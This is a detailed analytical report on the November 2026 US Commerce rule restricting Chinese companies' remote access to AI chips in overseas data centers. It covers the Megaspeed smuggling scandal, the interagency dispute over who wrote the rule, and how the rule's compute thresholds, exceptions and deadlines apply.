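Megaspeed is not the only Nvidia partner in the region to face such accusations. The head of Aperia, an early Cloud Partner of Nvidia's, has pleaded not guilty in Singapore to running a smuggling operation. Grunewald sees a pattern in these cases, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for.

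### Whether the scandal caused the rule

BIS announced the rule three days after Huang resigned and 17 days after the New York Times report of October 29. The scandal may not have caused the rule, since work on it had begun earlier. By the day of the resignation, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the department was finishing it.

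Washington would probably have considered a rule of this kind even without the scandal. BIS had asked for comments on remote access in October 2023 and was studying it again by August 2026, before the October 2026 report about the two Huangs.

The scandal is a better explanation for the timing. The long-awaited rule appeared within days of a crisis over the business it restricts. The Information also pointed to a motive, noting that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. This makes it plausible that the scandal hastened the release, but it is not direct evidence. If the department was already finishing the rule, it might have published it that month anyway.

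The rule's license requirement for data centers closely fits Megaspeed's rental business, but it would fit any other large operator with Chinese customers just as well, so the fit does not show that BIS wrote it with Megaspeed in mind. If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were all as fast as H100s, their aggregate TPP would be about 2.1 billion, roughly 180 times the rule's threshold for supplying Chinese companies.

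The list of countries only partly fits the Megaspeed case. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and had a large business in Malaysia, and the Bangkok firm OBON figures in the Supermicro case. Indonesia and Brazil have no obvious connection to either case. The new checks at foundries concern chip manufacturing, which was never at issue with Megaspeed, and the AI Diffusion Rule had been unenforced since May 2025. Officials may have adjusted parts of the rule in response to the scandal, particularly the choice of countries, but most of it addresses problems that existed independently of the scandal.

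The rule also does little about the part of the scandal that drew the most attention. None of its four parts deals with espionage or with executives' personal ties to customers. Smuggling chips into China was already illegal. The new license requirement for Malaysia and Singapore could help prevent smuggling, because it lets BIS examine some buyers before the chips leave. It would help less against the scheme alleged in the December indictment, in which the company placing the order concealed the real customer.

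Huang's resignation might also have affected the rule by removing a prominent opponent of tighter controls just as the government was deciding what to publish. However, he was out of office for only 11 days, and the rule remained in force after he returned.

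## How Treasury and the National Security Council came to write a Commerce rule

BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, issued the November 2026 rule, but its press release credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy for the president, with both directing and writing it. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on television that he was frustrated with Commerce, which had still not acted against Megaspeed. News reports that week blamed the delay on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

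### How BIS usually makes a rule

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Secretary maintains export controls in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and with other agencies where appropriate. BIS specialists normally draft the rules, since they know the control categories and deal with exporters every day. Other departments can ask for changes, and the White House budget office reviews significant rules before BIS publishes them. NSC staff often take part, mainly by setting the policy and settling disputes between departments. Treasury, whose main tools are financial sanctions and limits on investment, usually has a smaller role.

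It would therefore be normal for the White House to tell BIS to issue a rule, but unusual for other agencies to write it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

A few days before the release, The Information reported that Commerce itself was finalizing the rule. Both accounts can be true if Treasury and NSC staff wrote the text and BIS prepared it for publication. BIS specialists probably also helped with the content, because the rule amends technical provisions on foundries and chip categories. BIS has not said who drafted which part or when the work began.

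It is also unclear why BIS drew attention to the authorship. If Commerce hoped the rule would answer its critics, crediting two other agencies made that harder. The wording reads more like an attempt by Commerce to distance itself from the rule, though Treasury or the White House may have insisted on the credit.

Commerce will still have a large say in how strict the rule is in practice, because BIS runs the licensing.

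### The meetings of November 5

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from two Axios articles published on November 11. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the events. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) relies on six "high-level" sources who had been briefed on the discussions or, in some cases, had heard them.

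According to these sources, White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick and his top advisers to act against Megaspeed since the fall of 2025. In May 2026 President Trump, Lutnick and other officials received a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, had overseen the memo. At a later meeting, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials urged Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who runs BIS, to act. One source said Lutnick and Kessler "were refusing." When officials raised Megaspeed at meetings of deputies, Kessler reportedly replied, "That's a decision for the secretary."

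Trump reportedly approved action against suspected chip diversion three times, in May, in August and on November 5. One official accused Lutnick of "stalling it out" and said Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to change the president's mind about the export limit. If Trump did change his mind, Lutnick had persuaded him, at least for a while, and was not simply defying an order.

On November 5, Lutnick met Bessent, Rubio, Hegseth and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the BIS list of companies to which exports need a license that is usually refused. Lutnick said he did not know and would look into it. The others sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree but then muttered that he needed to check with the president, and someone suggested doing so that day.

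The group went to the Oval Office at about 5 p.m. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China," and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back, and the others told him the president had already decided. Nothing had happened when Axios published its account six days later.

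Commerce denies that the Situation Room exchange took place. "This is false. Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation," said its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer. She repeated the denial for the second article but did not immediately comment on the article's other allegations, including the Oval Office meeting and Trump's three approvals.

Bessent confirmed the disagreement in a CNBC interview on November 13. He said that Treasury, State, the Defense Department and the Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He told viewers to ask Commerce about its "internal processes."

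The dispute and Commerce's delay are therefore well established. The details of who stammered or muttered are less certain, because they make Lutnick look bad and probably came mostly from people who disagreed with him. He and Bessent were also old rivals, since both had wanted to be Treasury Secretary.

Axios's sources described action on November 5 against companies suspected of diverting chips, particularly Megaspeed. That could have been an Entity List designation alone, and Axios did not report that Trump approved the remote-access rule that day. But BIS credited the rule to Treasury, which Bessent runs, and the NSC, whose staff Rubio runs as National Security Adviser. Both were among the men who had pressed Lutnick in the Situation Room. Most likely, they stopped waiting for Commerce and had their own staff write the rule or take over an existing draft. Someone had probably started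 on it well before November 5, because ten days is very little time to write a four-part regulation.

### The disagreement over policy

Lutnick reportedly objected that China would retaliate. The concern was reasonable, since China dominates the processing of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and had restricted exports of them in 2025. Curi and Caputo's sources said he had spent the past year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war.

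Jensen Huang made a second argument, that selling China less powerful chips helps American security because Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia remain dependent on the United States and have less reason to develop alternatives. According to Caputo and Curi, he had largely persuaded both Trump and Lutnick. The decision to allow H200 sales followed his reasoning.

Officials on the other side wanted to deny China the computing power. Advanced chips can be used to develop AI for warfare and cyberattacks, and if access were cut off later, Chinese companies would still have the models they had already trained.

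An official could support H200 sales and still want Megaspeed on the Entity List, because the case for selling weaker chips openly does not justify letting smugglers supply the best ones. Trump apparently held both views. Bessent defended the limit as the president's own policy, saying Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not get Nvidia chips above the H100, according to the Associated Press's *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). This slightly misstated the policy, since BIS was by then licensing the somewhat better H200.

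The dependence argument works better for rented chips than for smuggled ones, because Washington can cut off rented chips by changing its rules, as it did in November. Fear of retaliation is a reason to avoid any new measure against China, so it explains Commerce's inaction on Megaspeed better than the dependence argument does.

### The Megaspeed inquiry and Nvidia's email

Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years by then. The two departments described the investigation on November 16 in their *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed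 Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The "no sell" list may not have stopped the supply. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate reportedly kept buying servers until February 2026. If so, either it found another seller or Nvidia did not enforce its own ban.

The departments did not mention an email that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, sent to the BIS agents in August 2025. The New York Times had reported on it a week earlier in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Teter asked about the investigation and wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Companies often talk to investigators about their own cases, but the agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked Kessler, their boss. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia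 had broken procedure and might taint the case.

A Commerce official told the Times that the agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Times's sources said the government moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it from any appearance of improper influence, and the investigation continued there. Axios went further than the Times when it summarized the report as saying that Kessler had abruptly stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened. Nvidia's email may well have led to the transfer, but this does not show that Nvidia wanted the inquiry stopped or that Kessler tried to stop it.

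A Commerce official said Kessler had not explicitly authorized Nvidia beforehand to contact the investigators (Mollman 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*). This contradicts Teter's email as the Times described it, unless Kessler had said something that Teter took as permission. Teter told two House committees on December 2 that he had written after learning that Singaporean authorities had questioned Alice Huang. He said he wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could help, and that he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to list Megaspeed or discouraged it from doing so. Nvidia says it communicates routinely with BIS.

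Complaints about Commerce go beyond Megaspeed. Former officials alleged that the department under Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, and described "chaos" and "micromanaging" (CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026)). A source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI (CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026)). In their joint statement, however, the departments credited the Megaspeed investigation to "excellent work" by Commerce under Lutnick.

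### Thirteen months without a new listing

BIS was free to put Megaspeed on the Entity List during the criminal investigation, because a listing requires a finding of risk rather than proof of a crime. Prosecutors sometimes ask agencies to hold off to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the June 2025 inspection. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that BIS should have listed the company when the investigation began, and that Commerce would not normally disregard other agencies' advice on such a matter.

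Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings. State, Defense and Energy also have seats, and Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee adds companies by majority vote, so State, Defense and Treasury could in principle have outvoted Commerce if Treasury took part. But BIS prepares and publishes the listings, which is presumably what Bessent meant by "the pen."

Axios reviewed the Federal Register and found that Commerce had not listed any company, including Megaspeed, in more than a year. Curi and Caputo described this as part of a broader slowdown in enforcing export restrictions, and said national security officials were increasingly frustrated by decisions to avoid antagonizing China.

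The long gap in listings is evidence against the idea that Commerce spared Megaspeed as a favor to Nvidia. If the department was listing nobody, it needed no special reason to leave Megaspeed off. Nvidia might still have had some influence on the case, but the wish to avoid a trade conflict explains the whole gap and matches what Lutnick reportedly said in the Oval Office.

BIS finally added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, the day Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. It was the first addition to the list since October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). BIS named seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate. Each now needs a license to receive any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will apply a presumption of denial.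 BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not say that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

BIS publicly cited evidence of a risk that officials had suspected since 2024. Republican Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has asked why it took a public scandal for Commerce to act.

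### Inquiries in Congress

Lutnick and Kessler were still in their posts on December 8. A White House official had said the day before that Trump "maintains complete confidence" in Lutnick. Some lawmakers have suggested removing Lutnick from office or taking away his authority over export controls.

Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. He was originally scheduled for a public hearing on December 10, but on December 1 the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that Lutnick planned to back out. Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling" and ordered Commerce to keep all its records on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Three people familiar with the talks said the White House had first told Lutnick not to attend, according to EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026).

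Scott threatened to compel Lutnick to appear, and the committee then announced a sworn, transcribed interview (Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). After critics objected to a closed session, Lutnick agreed to testify in public (Faisal (2026), in *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips*).

House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove wrote to Lutnick on November 19. They asked whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the investigation, whether Commerce officials had raised concerns about Kessler's involvement, and whether Lutnick had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia. They also asked when and why the case had moved to the Justice Department. Republican Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has said that lawmakers have questions for Kessler as well.

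Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, which will give them more power to investigate. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that oversees Commerce's funding, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department.

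## The license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies

BIS put its restriction on renting into a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. The section requires a license to move the chips if the person moving them knows that they are going to a data center that supplies significant compute to covered customers. Significant compute means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, and covered customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The section does not make renting itself an export. It is an end-use control, which means that the license requirement depends on what someone will do with the item. For example, a shipment of H100s to one data center in Frankfurt may need a license even if an identical shipment to a neighboring data center does not.

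### The chips and the shipments

According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24 covers items in categories 3A090 and 4A090, related items with the suffix ".z", and associated software and technology. It therefore covers the weaker data-center chips in 3A090.b as well as the H100 and its successors. The ".z" items matter because most AI chips reach a data center inside a server, which may belong to an encryption category such as 5A002 instead of 4A090. In an earlier version of its requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, BIS listed nine ".z" entries, including two for software, in addition to the two main categories.

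High-bandwidth memory (category 3A090.c) is the exception. Memory sold on its own normally goes to companies that package it with processors. Data centers get it as part of finished chips, which § 744.24 covers anyway.

The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers to data centers "wherever located", so the data center can be in Germany or Dubai. The list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo determines which customers count. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, misread the new restrictions as concerning data centers in those countries.

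However, "wherever located" probably does not include the United States. An American firm that buys a server and installs it in Virginia makes no export, reexport or in-country transfer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers likewise applies only to destinations outside the United States. BIS also describes the target of the new control as "overseas data centers". A Chinese company therefore seems able to rent chips in Virginia without anyone needing a license under § 744.24.

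American cloud companies must comply with the data-center control at their foreign sites, even though they are exempt from the separate license requirement for the five countries. An American provider that rents Alibaba enough chips in Singapore is subject to the same control as a Singaporean provider.

### Which customers count, and what access means

Section 744.24 applies when a company with no Chinese parent receives the hardware and has a Chinese company as a customer, whereas the older requirement covers hardware received by Chinese-owned companies themselves.

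A customer is covered if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in China, regardless of its employees' nationality. Employing a Chinese citizen does not make a Danish firm a covered customer. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore is covered because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. A subsidiary that an American car maker runs from Shanghai may be covered through its own headquarters, even though its parent is in Detroit. A Chinese developer that moved both its headquarters and its ultimate parent to Singapore would no longer be covered, at least on paper.

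BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. This check is broader than the ultimate-parent test. A 20 percent Chinese shareholding would not by itself make a company a covered customer, but a seller would have to find out whether the shareholder controlled the company.

The access can be "direct or indirect", and the data center can provide it "to or for" the covered customer. Access is ordinarily direct, with a Chinese developer renting servers and logging in to them. Indirect access most naturally means a lease through a reseller. The word "for" seems to extend the control to work done on a Chinese company's behalf, such as when a Singaporean contractor trains a model on rented chips and then hands it to a client in Hangzhou, even if the client never had an account with the data center.

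Paying to use a finished model is harder to classify. A company in Shenzhen might send questions to an American chatbot that runs in a data center in Ireland. The company doesn't choose the hardware or software, and it receives only text. The data center is still computing for a covered customer under a broad reading of the rule, but under a narrower reading the company is buying answers, much like the customers of online software stores in BIS's 2014 opinion. The narrower reading seems more sensible, because otherwise a company selling access to its model would have to work out how much of each chip served Chinese users. But BIS's wording does not clearly exclude the broad reading.

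The control applies to running models as well as training them. BIS mentioned only training in its May 2025 guidance, and it also emphasizes training in the summary of the November 2026 rule. But in its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to computing power "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. Including running extends the control considerably, because a company with a popular chatbot can need more chips to answer its users than it needed to train the model. A foreign data center that only runs a Chinese company's chatbot for customers in Indonesia can exceed the threshold.

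### What the supplier has to know

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. In practice, it must know, or be aware of a high probability, that the chips are going to a data center that will supply covered customers with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

Chips often change hands several times on the way to a data center. A server maker in Taiwan might sell to a distributor in Singapore, which sells to an operator in Jakarta. Each shipment is a separate transaction, and BIS judges each seller by what that seller knew. If the operator shows the distributor a business plan with Alibaba as its main tenant, the distributor has knowledge even if the server maker does not. The checks required of sellers, described in a later section, limit how much they can benefit from not knowing.

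### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data center can supply up to 758 of them to covered customers without reaching the threshold of 12,000,000. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so this is 94 full servers.

The number falls quickly for newer chips. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds without "sparsity", a technique that raises the advertised speed by skipping some calculations. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

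| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in GB300 systems | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 85 to 60 |

The range for Rubin arises because Nvidia gives two 4-bit speeds for the chip, one for training models and a higher one for running them. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, and the choice of speed determines whether a single rack needs a license under § 744.24. A rack's aggregate TPP is about 10.1 million at the lower speed, which is below the threshold, and 14.4 million at the higher speed, which is above it. Three GB300 racks, also with 72 chips each, exceed the threshold however their TPP is counted.

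Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 on 758 H100s would take about five months. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with nearly the same computing speed. It used 2,048 chips and finished in under two months. A developer that stayed below the threshold could therefore still do serious work, but it would be far behind companies that train on tens of thousands of newer chips. The threshold leaves room for start-ups, university spin-offs and companies that adapt existing models.

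#### Counting over time and across customers

TPP measures a chip's speed, so it doesn't depend on how long the chip is used. The simplest way to apply the threshold is to add up the TPP of all the chips that covered customers can use at any one moment. If a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s for one week and none for the rest of the year, it averages about 38 chips over the year, but during that week it can use 31.6 million aggregate TPP, well above the threshold. Counting the chips available at one moment fits BIS's concern with the "computing power level" available for advanced models. It also means that an idle reserved cluster counts in full, because the total doesn't depend on how heavily the customer uses the chips.

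One of the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions did specify a time period. It limited the TPP a recipient could obtain in a calendar year, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 aggregate TPP or more (a little over 200 H100s), according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. But that limit applied to purchases, which a company can easily add up over a year. Computing power is harder to total because a data center supplies it continuously and the same chip may serve several customers in turn.

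The license requirement can also depend on whether operators must add their covered customers together. BIS sometimes describes the recipient as "an entity" and sometimes as "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s at one site, each has about 1.6 million aggregate TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. The word "aggregate" suggests a combined total, and a limit per customer would make it easy for one Chinese group to avoid the requirement by dividing its lease among subsidiaries. A cautious operator would count all ten start-ups together. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for companies to raise in comments to BIS.

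#### A site in Johor with 2,000 H100s

For example, a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might plan to rent 2,000 H100s to an AI lab in Beijing. The lab is a covered customer, and the chips' aggregate TPP of 31.6 million is more than two and a half times the threshold. A distributor that knows about the lease needs a license under § 744.24 before it ships the chips. It would still need one if the lab leased them through a Japanese reseller, because BIS counts indirect access. If the lab reduced its order to 758 chips, § 744.24 would no longer require a license, though the separate requirement for Malaysia might.

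If the lease goes ahead and the operator later orders 500 chips for an Australian bank at the same site, those chips apparently need a license too. BIS requires one for chips "destined for use in data centers" that supply significant compute to covered customers. Read literally, this covers all chips bound for such a data center, including those the Beijing lab won't use. Suppliers would then need a license for every later expansion of the site, whoever the new capacity was for. That gives operators a strong reason to put their Chinese customers in a building of their own.

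### Linked data centers

BIS also applies the threshold across "linked data centers", so it may count separate buildings together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network lets them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A digital connection can be enough to link them. The firm advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

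A European cloud provider might set aside 300 H100s for a Chinese customer at each of three sites, in Frankfurt, Paris and Milan. Each site would supply the customer with about 4.7 million aggregate TPP, well under the threshold. If the sites are linked, their total is about 14.2 million, and anyone who knowingly ships covered chips to them needs a license. With 250 chips at each site, the total would be just under 11.9 million.

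Whether the three sites are linked depends on how they work together, so they need not share an owner, and sharing one is not enough. Large cloud companies commonly copy customers' data between sites and move work to another site when one is busy or fails, which is close to the description. Three sites that share only a billing system and an owner probably do not qualify.

It is less clear how a network is treated if it does only some of these things. A provider might replicate data among all its sites as a backup but never spread one customer's computing across them. BIS presumably wants to catch a customer that trains one large model on several medium-sized clusters. Such training requires constant exchange of data between the chips, and nightly backups do little to support it. But an operator that relied on this distinction would be taking a risk, because the description includes replicating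 data.

The Chinese customer could also split its computing among unrelated companies, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of four. Each data center would be below the threshold, and no operator would link its data center to another. The customer could still connect the four clusters with its own software. Training a single model over ordinary long-distance connections is slow, but running a finished model is easy to divide because each site can serve different users. Arguably, the customer's software links the sites, but the four operators might not know of the connection, and without that knowledge neither they nor their suppliers would need a license.

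### When a data center changes its customers

BIS applies § 744.24 to changes of use after the original shipment, because an operator might buy chips for local customers and later take on a Chinese one. According to BIS, if a foreign data center starts providing significant compute to covered customers, the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer" must obtain a license.

The license requirement relies on the definition of an in-country transfer, which covers a change in the chips' use or user even if the chips do not move. Under BIS's approach, an operator that reassigns a row of servers from a Thai bank to a Beijing lab has made a transfer and can need a license, just as it would to sell the servers. In its 2009 opinion, BIS considered only whether the provider shipped something to the customer. It now also considers what the provider does with its own hardware, so renting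 out servers can require a license even if it is not an export to the customer.

For example, a data center operator might buy 1,000 H100s in December 2026 for customers in its own region. The seller has no reason to expect Chinese customers, so it needs no license under § 744.24. If the operator agrees in December 2027 to rent all 1,000 to a company in Hangzhou, it must obtain a license before the service begins, because the chips' aggregate TPP is 15.8 million. The rental does not put the seller in violation, because the seller did not know about it at the time of the sale. If the seller had seen a plan to bring in Chinese tenants once the site was running, it might have needed a license.

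The operator would be in the same position if it had bought the chips secondhand. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies whether or not the chips' current holder took part in the original transaction. A year before the rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that US controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity". The firm was writing partly for landlords who provide space and power for their tenants' servers and who may have assumed that export controls were not a material concern. It told them they could be liable because of a tenant, or even a tenant's tenant.

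A data center can also cross the threshold without signing a new customer. This happens if an existing lease grows from 700 H100s to 800, or if the operator replaces 500 H100s with 500 B200s, which raises the aggregate TPP from 7.9 million to 18 million. An acquisition could have the same effect. If a Chinese group buys a Dutch company that rents 1,000 H100s, the Dutch company becomes a covered customer because its ultimate parent is now in China, even though the servers are unchanged. It is debatable whether the operator has then "made a transfer", but it would be unwise to assume that it has not.

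### Why a small share of American content is no defense

Under the *de minimis* rule, US export controls normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value, which for most destinations means 25 percent or less. A foreign manufacturer could build a large computing system with its own cooling, networking and storage, add some American AI components, and argue that those components are too small a share of the whole for the EAR to apply.

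Under Section 744.24, companies that reexport or transfer such a product may not rely on *de minimis* if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a prohibited end use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, meaning that the covered American item inside the product remains subject to the control even after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign-made system or combined it with foreign goods.

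For an ordinary AI server this changes little, because the AI chips are usually the most expensive part and would exceed 25 percent anyway. It matters more for larger systems and for components worth less than a whole chip. The phrase "at any point in the supply chain" may be more demanding, because it could mean that a company far down the chain loses the exemption over something an earlier seller knew.

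### The exception for recommender systems

BIS does not require a license under § 744.24 for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. A recommender system predicts what a person will want to see or buy next and ranks products, videos or advertisements accordingly. BIS reasons that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models.

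This exception is valuable to the largest Chinese renters of chips. ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on recommendations, and they have many users outside China whom they can serve faster from nearby data centers. Without the exception, ordinary shopping sites and video apps could have lost their hardware unless their suppliers got licenses. The exception depends on how the chips are used, so it covers chips that ByteDance uses to recommend videos but not chips for training a chatbot.

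BIS's reason is persuasive for a retailer's product suggestions, because such a system cannot write code for a cyberattack or help design a weapon. It is less persuasive for social media, because BIS names "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of giving Chinese companies computing power, and a recommender determines which posts people see. One possible answer is that cutting off American chips would not change who controls the feed, since a social media company can rank posts on weaker hardware, even if less well.

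The two uses are hard to separate in practice because the same chips can do both kinds of work. A customer could rent 3,000 H100s for recommendations and use 2,000 of them at night to train a language model without the operator noticing. Operators often cannot see which programs their customers run, and many customers encrypt their data and would object to operators reading their code.

An operator can still observe some of a customer's activity from outside. Training a large language model typically keeps many chips busy together for days or weeks, with heavy traffic among them. The load from serving recommendations follows users' habits, peaking in the evening and falling before dawn. But recommenders also need training, often every day on new data, and from outside this can look much like training a language model. The two kinds of model are also becoming more similar. Companies increasingly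 build recommenders from transformers, the type of neural network used in chatbots, and some adapt a language model to predict clicks. A retailer might then use one model both to choose products and to answer customers' questions about them. The exception covers choosing products but probably not answering questions.

The threshold is also harder to apply when a customer uses its chips for both exempt and other work. If exempt work does not count toward the threshold, which seems to be the point of the exception, a customer with 3,000 H100s needs no license as long as it uses no more than 758 of them for other work. The operator would have to know how the customer divides its chips, and would mostly have to take the customer's word for it. A contract could reserve certain servers for recommendations and let the operator inspect them, which would at least make a false statement riskier.

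### How BIS will decide on applications

BIS will review license applications under § 744.24 case by case. For example, it could approve a cluster of H200s for a car maker's driver-assistance software and refuse a cluster of Rubin chips for a developer with military clients.

This is more lenient than the policy for Chinese companies that want to own the same chips abroad. If Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia applies to buy B200s for its own data center, BIS presumes denial. If a Malaysian operator applies to buy them and rent them to the subsidiary, BIS does not presume denial, even though Alibaba could use the same chips in the same country. BIS said in its press release that it was "further aligning" the protections on remote access with the controls on physical shipments. The license requirements are now more closely aligned, but the standards for granting licenses still differ.

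One can reasonably argue for treating chips that a Chinese company rents differently from chips it owns. A foreign operator that keeps the chips can cut off a customer, and BIS can threaten the operator's future supply if it does not. Both are harder when the Chinese company owns the hardware. Rented chips are also less likely to end up in China, provided the operator is honest.

The standard leaves applicants uncertain about what to expect. The closest guide is the set of conditions on remote users that BIS attached to H200 sales to China in January 2026. BIS could impose similar terms on a data center abroad, where it has more influence over the operator than over a buyer in China. But sites that were already above the threshold when the rule was published have only 90 days to obtain a license, so BIS would have to decide quickly to be of much use to them.

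## The 90-day deadline and the dispute over legal authority

The 90 days end on February 17, 2027. By then, any data center that was already supplying more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to covered customers before November 19, 2026 must have a license to continue or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". This clause, § 744.24(b)(3), is probably the legally weakest part of the data-center control. BIS has authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and an operator that keeps an existing tenant on the same machines is not obviously doing any of these.

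### What operators must do by February 17

Suppose an operator in Dubai has been renting 5,000 H100s to an AI developer in Beijing since 2025. The chips have an aggregate TPP of about 79 million. The operator can apparently continue the lease until February 17 while it seeks a license. It would need no license if it ended the lease or cut it to 758 chips, because the clause applies only to a data center that "wishes to continue providing these services".

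The grace period covers the existing service but apparently not new hardware, so a supplier that knows about the lease seems to need a license for any chips it ships to the site during that period. Morrison Foerster notes a separate, conditional 30-day savings clause for shipments already on their way. A lease that takes a site over the threshold for the first time after November 19 gets no grace period.

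Applying for a license is probably not enough, since BIS wrote that operators must "obtain" one. The EAR give BIS up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions, do not count. An operator that applied on the day the rule took effect could therefore still be waiting on February 17 without BIS having missed its own deadline. BIS could fix this by announcing that operators with pending applications may continue. By early December, no such guidance or license decision under § 744.24 had become public. Decisions may stay private, because the law generally keeps licensing information confidential.

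The recommender exception seems to apply to existing leases too. BIS states the exception directly after the 90-day requirement in its explanation of the rule, and exempting a new lease for ranking videos but not an identical existing one would make little sense. A site that Chinese customers use only for recommendations should therefore have no deadline.

A site with mixed uses is harder, and Morrison Foerster discusses the interaction between the deadline and the exception separately. The operator has to decide before February whether to trust a customer's description of how it divides its chips. It could ask for a written certification, or apply for a license in case the exception does not cover everything. Applying is safer, but it would give BIS a detailed account of the customer and its work.

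### What "future export restrictions" could mean

BIS has not defined the phrase, but it must mean more than a license requirement for new chips going to the site, because § 744.24 already requires suppliers to get a license if they know about the Chinese customer.

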